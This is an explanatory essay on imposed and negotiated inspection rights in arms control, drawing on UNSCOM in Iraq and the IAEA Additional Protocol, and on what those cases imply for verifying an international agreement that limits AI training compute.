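# Imposed and negotiated inspection access: Iraq, the arms control treaties and what an AI agreement could obtain

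## What a right of inspection consists of

In arms control, a right of inspection is a legal entitlement to enter places on a state's territory and check whether that state is meeting its obligations. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties contain such rights, and the UN Security Council has sometimes ordered a country to admit inspectors regardless of its consent. No treaty yet gives anyone a comparable right over artificial intelligence, though several groups of researchers have drafted agreements that would need one. For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training and send inspectors to check compliance. Any such agreement has to settle who could lawfully enter a data center (a site with specialized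 computers where companies train and run AI models) and on what terms.

The terms of a right of inspection matter as much as the right itself. A treaty can open every building in a country to inspectors but give the host a month to empty them first. Even if it allows inspectors to reach a site within hours, it can let a committee vote to block the visit. Any two rights of inspection can be compared on six features, which are illustrated below with examples from one invented treaty on AI.

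| Feature | The question it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Who can start an inspection? | Any member state may request one against any other. |
| Stop | Who can prevent it? | It goes ahead unless eight of the council's 15 members vote against it within a day. |
| Places | Where may inspectors go? | They may enter any building that draws more than 10 megawatts of electricity. |
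| Notice | How soon do they arrive? | They reach the gate six hours after naming the building. |
| Withholding | What may the host keep from them? | The operator may cover its screens but not its racks of chips. |
| Refusal | What follows if the host says no? | The other members may stop selling it chips. |

The second row depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose six members of that council want an inspection, five oppose it and four abstain. If an inspection needs eight votes, a majority, to be approved, this one fails. If it proceeds unless eight members vote to block it, it goes ahead. Governments that do not want to offend either side can abstain, which helps the opponents of the inspection under the first rule and its supporters under the second.

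A host can have legitimate reasons to withhold information from inspectors. Every large site holds secrets that have no bearing on the treaty, and the inspectors may come from a rival power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, calls this a transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as sharpest where even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal something strategic. Arms control has a partial remedy called managed access, a set of rules that let the host shroud or restrict what inspectors see while still allowing them to judge compliance.

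A state with something to hide may lose less by refusing an inspection than by allowing it, unless the treaty penalizes refusal. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point to nuclear practice, where others can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a real violation. They add that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation in itself.

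If a negotiator secured the most favourable version of every feature for the inspectors, they would have anytime-anywhere access. They would have the right to inspect any place in a country immediately, and the host could not refuse or delay the inspection.

### Order and consent

Foreign inspectors have no general right to enter a country. The United Nations Charter is based on the sovereign equality of its members, and Article 2(7) bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Most governments would see activity inside a private data center as such a matter. But the article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace.

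Under Chapter VII, the UN Security Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then decide on measures short of force (Article 41), and if it considers those inadequate it may use force (Article 42). All members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions (Article 25). Article 41 gives examples of measures, such as cutting trade and diplomatic relations. Inspection is not among them, but the list is open-ended. In 1991 the Council relied on Chapter VII to order Iraq to admit weapons inspectors, in *Resolution 687 (1991)* and the later Resolution 707. This is imposed access, which a state must give because the Council has ordered it. Article 39 does not confine threats to weapons, so the Council could in principle make the same finding about an AI project.

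Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an imposed inspection. They are China, France, Russia (which holds the former Soviet seat), the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an inspection of itself. Imposed access has therefore only ever bound other states. For AI, this leaves out the countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centers of most frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, counts more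 large AI sites in the United States than anywhere else. It lists two in Malaysia, which has no veto and so could have inspections imposed on it.

The other source of access is consent. A state signs a treaty, and the inspectors may do only what the treaty allows. This is negotiated access, and the state can bargain over each of the six features before signing. Its main advantage is that it can apply to the permanent members. As Baker and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union directly verified each other's compliance with nuclear arms agreements.

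The drawback of negotiated access is that governments leave out whatever they find too intrusive. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests ended in 1963 with a treaty that omitted underground tests, the ones that would have required intrusive verification. A state can also decline to join.

When a state refuses access, a negotiated right of inspection may depend on the UN Security Council, as an imposed one does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities under treaties, cannot itself compel a state to comply. Baker and colleagues describe its main recourse as reporting apparent non-compliance to the Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would have the same problem.

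### What there would be to inspect

Drafters of AI agreements concentrate on computing hardware because algorithms and datasets are easy to copy and therefore hard to track. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, frontier AI requires computing power, which takes up space, uses electricity, can be counted and restricted, and comes from few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

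An AI chip is a processor designed to do the arithmetic behind AI models very quickly. Analysts usually give the size of a site in "H100-equivalents", after the H100 chip made by the American company Nvidia, even when the site contains other chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives figures that imply a top speed of about 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second for one H100.

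Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The largest in its late-2026 data is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts and is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares this with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. These are outside estimates, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

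A training run is the computation, lasting days to months, that produces an AI model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, and one such operation is a FLOP. The total is simply the number of chips, times their speed, times the duration. Teague and colleagues cite the run in which Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model, with 16,384 H100s working over 54 days. If the chips averaged half their top speed, that comes to

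16,384 × (0.5 × 10^15) × 4.67 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A FLOP threshold is a point on this scale above which a rule applies. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The Llama run used nearly 40 times the 10^24 limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ban, with thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

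The numbers differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues say this openly and chose a low number out of caution. Wherever the limit is set, better algorithms will keep raising what a developer can achieve with a training run just below it.

By the same arithmetic, assuming half speed, Meta's 16,384 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 34 hours, and Colossus 2 would need less than half an hour if its operator could devote the whole site to one run. An inspector who has to announce a visit a day or two ahead could easily arrive after a forbidden run has finished.

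### Hidden clusters and forbidden uses

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into two tasks. The first is to establish that nobody is hiding a large cluster (a cluster is a body of chips under one controller). The second is to establish that the known clusters run only what the agreement allows. Inspectors can succeed at one task and fail at the other. They could locate every data center in the world without learning what the chips are computing, and one site may host many clusters and many customers' jobs at the same time. They could also have complete records from every known site and still miss a site they don't know about. A government intent on cheating will look for the weaker check, so Baker and colleagues treat the chance of catching it as roughly the chance of detection at the weakest point.

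Sites are either declared, meaning the state has reported them to the inspecting body, or undeclared. At a declared site, inspectors start with an address and an inventory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the basic routine: visit the data center, count the chips and set up cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. They think this could begin immediately, given physical access. Working out what the chips have been used for is much harder, though inspectors at least know where the chips are and can reach them.

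Before an undeclared site can be inspected, someone has to suspect it. The suspicion will often come from national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence), and the accusing state may have to reveal something about its sources to name the place. The right of access then has to extend to a building that the host says has nothing to do with AI, such as a warehouse or part of a military base. A right that broad also covers many buildings that really have nothing to do with AI, so even governments that intend to comply have a reason to resist it.

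The smaller a useful cluster can be, the more often the problem would arise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling plant for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

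The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain. It comes from one piece of open research, in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten allow that intelligence agencies may do better, but concealment would make sites harder to find. They do not think anyone could rule out an undetected site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in a state that is trying to hide one.

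How easily a forbidden run could be hidden depends heavily on the compute threshold. At half speed, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, so under the draft by Scher and colleagues a cluster too small for satellites to notice could complete a forbidden run within a month. That is presumably part of why they would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would need more than 60 years, and even 100,000 would need almost eight months. A high threshold makes hiding much harder but permits far larger models. Even then, Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could spread one run over several medium-sized sites.

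Chip records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch's data, that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They expect that much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Much less is known about where the chips are, however, as Epoch's catalogue of large sites covered only 15 percent of the total. Teague and colleagues considered whether a state might hide chips on the seabed and judged this less likely than using an underground hall or a building disguised as ordinary industry, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

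## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: access ordered by the Security Council

Inspectors in Iraq after 1991 had the closest thing to anytime-anywhere access in modern arms control, at least on paper. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out early the next year. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal cease-fire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons program and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and let inspectors verify that it had done so. Twelve members voted for the resolution, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq accepted three days later. According to a timeline from PBS, the American public broadcaster, Iraqi nuclear scientists had already received orders to hide their work.

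### The terms

The IAEA inspected Iraq's nuclear program, and the Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect its other weapons programs. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until 1997.

Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it held and where. UNSCOM would then carry out "immediate on-site inspection" at the declared sites and at any undeclared sites that UNSCOM itself designated. The resolution repeatedly required Iraq to accept its disarmament "unconditionally", but it did not specify how much inspectors could see once they arrived at a site.

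Even an imposed inspection needs some practical agreement with the host. In May 1991 the UN Secretary-General and Iraq's foreign minister exchanged letters on the status, privileges and immunities of UNSCOM's staff. The UN Office of Legal Affairs later printed the letters in its Treaty Series as *No. 28142. United Nations and Iraq* (2000). According to UNSCOM's summary in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), the letters and the resolutions gave its staff the right to move anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site, copy any relevant record, take photographs from the ground or the air, and interview people, and required Iraq to keep them safe.

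The first serious obstruction came within weeks, in late June 1991. Inspectors tried to intercept Iraqi vehicles carrying calutrons, which are large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away, according to UNSCOM's chronology on the United Nations website. The Council sent a high-level mission to Baghdad, and Iraq promised the mission immediate access to sites and the right to stop and search moving vehicles. The inspectors eventually obtained the calutrons and supervised their destruction.

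In August the Council turned the promise into an order. In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which passed unanimously, it demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to all areas, facilities, equipment, records and means of transportation that the inspectors wished to see. It also told Iraq to stop moving or destroying weapons material and to let inspectors fly over the whole country. (Iraq's secret nuclear work also prompted a reform of the IAEA's ordinary inspections, which produced the Additional Protocol.)

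By the end of 1991 the six features of the right stood as follows.

| Feature | Terms in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Trigger | UNSCOM or the IAEA decided alone. No state had to request a visit or approve it. |
| Stop | Iraq had no right to object. Only a new Council decision, open to veto, could end the inspections. |
| Places | Inspectors could enter any area or building and search any vehicle, declared or not. |
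| Notice | None. A team could name the site on arrival. |
| Withholding | Nothing. The Council held that UNSCOM alone judged which documents, sites and materials were subject to inspection. |
| Refusal | No fixed penalty. The ban on Iraq's exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. |

The terms favoured the inspectors in every row but the last. The ban on exports, including oil, was a heavy penalty, but it was already in force and applied to Iraq's disarmament as a whole. Each time Iraq turned a team away, the Council had to decide how to respond.

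### The refusals

In September 1991 IAEA inspectors found a large store of documents on Iraq's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took back some of the documents. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the site's parking lot. Iraq let them go after the Council's president threatened enforcement action.

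The following July, Iraq kept a team out of its Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. UNSCOM had information that the building held archives on banned weapons. When inspectors went in, they did not find the archives, and Iraq treated this as proof that the suspicion had been wrong. UNSCOM thought the evidence inside was consistent with someone having removed material during the wait. The failure to find the archives fits either account, and this ambiguity is a large part of what a host gains from delay.

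In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft from flying into the country. France, the United Kingdom and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq let the flights resume. The bombing was also a response to Iraqi incursions into the demilitarized zone on the Kuwaiti border.

Inspections then continued for three years with much less trouble over entry. In a letter, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, counted 104 teams that had worked in Iraq since the ministry dispute without asking to enter a comparable headquarters. *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003), the Congressional Research Service's collection of the Council's resolutions, includes the letter.

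Problems over access returned when UNSCOM began looking for the people responsible for Iraq's concealment. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs, left for Jordan. Iraq then handed over many weapons documents from a chicken farm and blamed him for concealing them. UNSCOM suspected a wider operation involving the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected the regime, and in March 1996 it began asking to enter the premises of such organisations.

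According to Ekéus's log, the first attempt began at 9 p.m. on a Friday, when a team arrived at a building in Baghdad that Iraq identified as the Ministry of Irrigation and a senior official turned it away. The inspectors surrounded the building. Iraq offered to let Ekéus's deputy walk through with some foreign diplomats to confirm that it was a ministry, but UNSCOM declined. In the morning Iraq let the ministry's employees in to work, over UNSCOM's objection. Ekéus and Aziz spoke by telephone several times, and about 17 hours after the team had arrived, 13 inspectors entered. Others soon joined them.

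The inspectors found nothing. Aziz argued that the delay could not have mattered, because more than 50 inspectors with 16 vehicles were watching the exits and UNSCOM's helicopters were photographing the site. His argument is fair for missiles, which the team was partly looking for, but much weaker for documents in a building full of employees. A data center operator could erase a log in far less than 17 hours.

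In June 1996 Iraq denied another team access to four of the six sites the team wanted to inspect. On 12 June the Council deplored the refusals in Resolution 1060 and repeated its demand for access. Iraq refused access again the next day. On 14 June the Iraqi pilot aboard an UNSCOM helicopter would not let it fly over one of the blocked sites, according to the United Nations' *Report by the Chief Inspector of UNSCOM 150 on the helicopter incident* (1996). The Council passed three more resolutions on access within a year and a half.

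| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 1060, June 1996 | 15–0–0 | Repeated its demand, with no penalty |
| 1115, June 1997 | 15–0–0 | Demanded access to officials for interviews, suspended its reviews of the sanctions, and threatened measures against the officials responsible |
| 1134, October 1997 | 10–0–5 | Threatened to bar those officials from foreign travel |
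| 1137, November 1997 | 15–0–0 | Imposed the travel ban |

A travel ban on some officials is a mild penalty for a government already under a near-total trade embargo. *Iraqi Violations of UN Resolutions since the Gulf War* (1997), published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, says the Council responded "with diminishing vigor". It notes that the Council last found Iraq in "material and unacceptable breach" in June 1993. The wording mattered because the American and British governments treated such findings as grounds for using force.

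China, Egypt, France, Kenya and Russia abstained on Resolution 1134. Six days later Iraq announced that it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Iraq saw the split vote as an opportunity. Over the next two weeks Iraq turned inspectors away because of their nationality and moved equipment that UNSCOM was monitoring, and somebody tampered with UNSCOM's cameras. When Iraq ordered the Americans out, UNSCOM withdrew most of its staff. The staff returned about a week later, after Russia reached an agreement with Iraq.

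Iraq had long accused the United States of using UNSCOM to gather military intelligence. Ekéus rejected this as baseless in 1996, but American press reports in early 1999 lent the accusation some support. This is a problem for anyone designing an inspectorate, because UNSCOM depended on governments for aircraft, experts and intelligence, and this help gave Iraq a credible reason to object.

### Bargaining over unconditional access

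Ekéus went to Baghdad a week after Resolution 1060 and came back with a compromise. Iraq promised again to give immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to every site. UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns, and Ekéus issued special procedures for "sensitive" sites. He expected there to be very few of these sites, which Iraq identified as those of three intelligence and security services, the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard.

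Under the procedures, inspectors accepted some delay before entering a site. In return, they controlled the entrances and exits and watched from helicopters, and Iraq was supposed to freeze all movement inside. This was a negotiated form of managed access, which the Security Council's order had not allowed for.

Ekéus later told the British inquiry into the 2003 war that every Council member except the United States and the United Kingdom welcomed the arrangement. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* also cites Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who led the later inspections. Blix wrote that the critics saw the procedures as a limit on rights the Council had laid down, and that the Iraqis certainly read them that way. A declassified Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?*, is fairly sympathetic to Ekéus. It reports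 that he believed he had no other means of compelling Iraq, and that he argued he had gained something, including a commitment to allow inspections at any site. According to the note, Iraq went on to use the procedures to delay and limit access.

The first test came in July 1996, when Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site, saying that the route passed through "presidential areas". Iraq blocked the team again two days later, and Ekéus ended the mission. Aziz then offered a visit, and the place turned out to be a transport and communications site of the Special Republican Guard. Iraq said the suspicious vehicles nearby had been carrying concrete pillars that looked like Scud missiles.

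A worse failure followed in September 1997. Inspectors waiting to enter a sensitive site filmed people moving files, burning documents and tipping the ash into a river. The cordon let the inspectors see this, but they had agreed to stay outside while it happened.

Iraq next declared a group of "presidential sites" entirely off limits, and by January 1998 there were eight of them. A UN survey team measured them at about 31.5 square kilometres, nearly a third of it artificial lakes. Most of the buildings were guesthouses and villas. In *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*, Diamond and Leklem write that an American-led attack may have been only days away when Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, reached a settlement in Baghdad on 23 February.

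Annan's memorandum of understanding with Aziz created a special group for the eight sites, made up of UNSCOM and IAEA experts accompanied by senior diplomats. Detailed procedures followed in March:

- The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decided whether an entry was needed, and on what day and at what hour.
- Iraq received notice at a time the inspectors chose, including the size of the team.
- At least two diplomats went with each team, as observers who could report to the head of the group.
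- The team had to behave in keeping with the nature of the site and consider any Iraqi comments before entering a building, but the decision remained its own.

All other places stayed under UNSCOM's existing procedures. The Council endorsed the memorandum in Resolution 1154 and warned of "severest consequences" for any violation.

On paper, the agreement gave Iraq little beyond some ceremony and a few witnesses. The Washington Institute objected mainly to a clause in which UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "national security, sovereignty and dignity", because similar wording in 1996 had given Iraq an excuse for obstruction. The timing may have mattered more than these terms, because Iraq had a month after the signing, and considerably longer after its first refusals, to remove anything it did not want the inspectors and diplomats to see. The Arms Control Association, an American research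 group, dates the first visits to the eight sites from 25 March to 4 April, with 20 diplomats and 88 UNSCOM staff.

### The end of UNSCOM and the return in 2002

The improvement lasted until August 1998, when Iraq suspended cooperation on disarmament and restricted monitoring at declared sites. On 31 October it stopped working with UNSCOM altogether. The Council condemned both steps in Resolutions 1194 and 1205. Iraq relented in mid-November under threat of American and British air strikes, but in December Richard Butler, Ekéus's successor, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. UNSCOM's staff left on 16 December. The United States and the United Kingdom began four days of bombing that night, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

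A year later the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained, and Iraq did not admit the new inspectors for almost three years.

The prospect of an invasion changed the situation. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply and warned of serious consequences. Its terms were the strongest yet, giving inspectors the right to "immediate, unimpeded, unconditional, and unrestricted access", including to underground areas, and to private interviews with anyone they chose. The Council also set aside the special arrangements made in 1998 for presidential sites, so inspectors could enter them on the same terms as any other site.

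Iraq agreed within a week, while American and British forces were gathering in the region. Inspections resumed on 27 November. By its own count, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections, between six and seven a day, before it withdrew on 18 March 2003. They covered 411 sites, 88 of which were new to inspectors. The IAEA made its own visits to nuclear sites. Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, told the Council in January that Iraq had opened every site his teams had asked to see, promptly in all cases but one. He had more difficulty getting private interviews. The invasion began two days after the inspectors left.

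### Two readings of the record

The first evidence that imposed access worked is what UNSCOM destroyed. By October 1996 it had supervised the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical warfare agent, 28,000 chemical munitions and large stocks of the ingredients, as well as the 48 operational missiles that Iraq first declared and Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological weapons. Under its questioning, Iraq expanded its account of its chemical program from 88 pages to 440. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

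Al Hakam also shows that access has limits. Iraq passed the plant off as a producer of animal feed and pesticide and, according to the Washington Institute, kept its real purpose secret for four years despite inspections. UNSCOM worked it out largely by other means. It compared the equipment and bacterial growth media that Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for, used information from other governments and interviewed more than 50 Iraqis.

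Access also failed to produce confidence. In a June 1996 press briefing, Ekéus described trucks that carried weapons around the country and returned to their original sites when the inspectors left (United Nations, 1996). Iraq answered that it had secretly destroyed everything in 1991. Later evidence favours that answer, at least on chemical weapons. But Iraq had destroyed them without the supervision that Resolution 687 required, had lied repeatedly about other programs and kept refusing entry, so few governments believed it. The presumption that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, which Baker and colleagues found in nuclear practice, would have given the wrong result here.

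A competing explanation is that the inspectors got in only because Iraq was a defeated state, under sanctions and exposed to attack. Much of the record supports this. Iraq gave way in September 1991 after a threat of enforcement, in January 1993 after bombing, in February 1998 when an attack appeared close, and in November 2002 during preparations for an invasion. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1060 unanimously but attached no penalty, and Iraq ignored it within a day.

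Iraq sometimes gave way to diplomacy rather than force. Ekéus credited the Council's quick and united reaction, without any public threat of force, for getting his team into the ministry in March 1996. Russian diplomacy brought UNSCOM back in November 1997. Force was also a poor way to keep access, as opposed to regaining it. After the bombing of December 1998, neither UNSCOM nor its successor was in the country for nearly four years.

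Sanctions had a similar defect. Iraq could export freely again only once the Council agreed that it had disarmed completely, so partial compliance brought no definite reward. In 1994 and 1995 Iraq threatened to end cooperation unless the Council moved towards lifting the sanctions. From the end of 1996 the Council eased the pressure, for good humanitarian reasons, by letting Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and in February 1998 it raised the ceiling on sales to about $5.3 billion every 180 days. This relief did not depend on Iraq giving inspectors access, and it probably left Iraq with less reason to do so.

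The second reading is more accurate for the sites Iraq cared about most. Inspectors could mostly do their work at weapons plants and depots, and Iraq steadily helped them destroy the chemical stocks. The worst confrontations from 1996 on were over ministries, guard units, security services and palaces, where Iraq could say that its survival was at stake. The AI equivalents would be data centers that a government uses for military or intelligence work. Iraq's record suggests that a Security Council order would not get inspectors into them unless the Council's members were also prepared to enforce it.

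## The IAEA Additional Protocol: complementary access

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly before 1991 without discovering its nuclear weapons program. They checked the reactors and fuel that Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists did weapons work in other buildings there. The inspectors had no right to look inside those buildings.

The IAEA's members wrote the Additional Protocol to close this gap. Its main tool is complementary access, which gives inspectors the right to visit places that routine inspections don't cover, including some that the state has never reported. This right is in regular use in more countries than any other right to enter undeclared places, so it is the best evidence of what governments will accept without having lost a war or received a Security Council order.

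### Inspection as an audit

The older rules follow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five countries that hold a veto in the Security Council. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on a model text, INFCIRC/153.

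Under this model an inspection resembles an audit. The state reports accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the reports with the records, measure the material and monitor it between visits with cameras and seals. On routine inspections they may enter only "strategic points", which the IAEA and the state agree on in advance for each facility. They give a week's notice for most facilities and 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, though they may make some visits unannounced. A reactor receives at most a sixth of a person-year of routine inspection annually. The state can reject individual inspectors.

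The drafters wanted to protect the nuclear industry from disruption and commercial spying, and the text requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow. They also let a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor, and the arrangement it makes with the IAEA must not involve classified knowledge of that use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) mentions continuing consultations with states that plan nuclear-powered navies. If an AI agreement exempted military computing on similar terms, inspectors could lose track of many chips that the state had properly declared.

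### The special inspection and its record

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may seek a special inspection if it considers the information from a state inadequate, and this inspection can extend to places outside the agreed points. The IAEA and the state must consult at once, and the IAEA may then obtain extra access "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the matter goes to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors. The Board can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it without delay. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the Security Council.

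The IAEA has rarely carried out special inspections. It made one in Romania in 1992 at the request of the new government, which wanted to expose the secret separation of a small amount of plutonium under the Ceaușescu dictatorship. Because Romania wanted the inspection, the case shows little about how the procedure works against an unwilling state.

North Korea was such a state. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the IAEA soon found that samples of its plutonium did not fit the history it had declared. The IAEA suspected that two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex held waste that would reveal how much plutonium North Korea had made. The evidence included American satellite images, which the Board saw in a closed meeting. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and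 had nothing to do with its nuclear program, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty, and the inspection never took place.

The IAEA did not request a special inspection in Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, in September 2007. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused further visits. Some analysts urged the IAEA to demand a special inspection. In June 2011 the Board voted to find Syria in non-compliance, called on it to give access to all the sites and people the IAEA needed, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

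After 1993, asking for a special inspection amounted to a public accusation, and a refusal would have shown again that the IAEA could not enforce its request. The Additional Protocol was instead meant to make visits outside the agreed points an ordinary part of the IAEA's work.

### A wider declaration

The IAEA could make some improvements without a new treaty, such as studying satellite images, asking for the designs of new plants earlier and taking environmental samples wherever its inspectors were entitled to go. Other improvements required more legal authority. The preparations were slow, and the first of the three volumes of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers the years from 1991 to 1996. The Board approved the model text, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Each state then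 had to decide whether to sign its own version.

Under Article 1 the protocol is added to a state's existing safeguards agreement and prevails where the two conflict. Article 2 widens what the state must report. INFCIRC/153 was mainly about nuclear material itself, whereas the protocol also covers the activities around it. The state has to declare:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material
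- every building on a nuclear site, and what it is for
- factories that make certain equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium
- uranium mines, stocks of ore concentrate and some kinds of waste
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment
- its plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

Article 3 requires the first declaration within 180 days and updates once a year. A dishonest state can leave out a secret plant, but the more it has to declare, the more its account has to agree with satellite images, trade records and what inspectors see elsewhere, which makes an omission easier to notice. An AI agreement could copy this fairly directly by requiring declarations of chip factories, chip sales, and existing and planned data centers.

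### Where inspectors may go, and why

Many governments feared that a longer declaration would lead to an audit of every laboratory and workshop on it. Article 4 therefore forbids the IAEA to verify the declaration "mechanistically or systematically". Articles 4 to 6 set out what inspectors may do at each kind of place.

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do | If the state is "unable" to give access |
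|---|---|---|---|
| Any building on a declared nuclear site | To check that nothing is undeclared, on a selective basis | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No exception |
| Declared mines, ore stocks and waste stores | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, check records | No exception |
| Other declared places, such as a centrifuge workshop | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | Look around, take samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
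| Anywhere else in the country | The same | Take environmental samples, and look around or measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring place or by other means |

The right in the bottom row matters most for finding a hidden plant, and it is also the weakest. Inspectors may name any location in the country, but at first they may only take samples there. They have no right to read documents or search the building, and the protocol gives them no general power to question its staff.

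The state may also withhold access if it is "unable" to give it, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA without delay, perhaps by letting inspectors take samples just outside the site. The protocol does not define "unable". A government might argue that its constitution protects private premises, or that the site is a military base. The IAEA can reject the explanation and take the matter to the Board, but by then it is in much the same position as it was with North Korea.

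The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting any place outside a declared site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the minimum for certain inspections at declared facilities is two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The shorter period applies when inspectors are already visiting a site and want to see another building on it. At Tuwaitha, this rule would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings the same day. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit. The visit must take place during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state may send escorts, provided they do not delay the inspectors.

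When the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency, it must normally let the state explain before requesting access. It can request access first if it thinks delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it still may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to answer. Asking first avoids many unnecessary visits to honest states, but a dishonest state also learns from the question which place has drawn the agency's attention.

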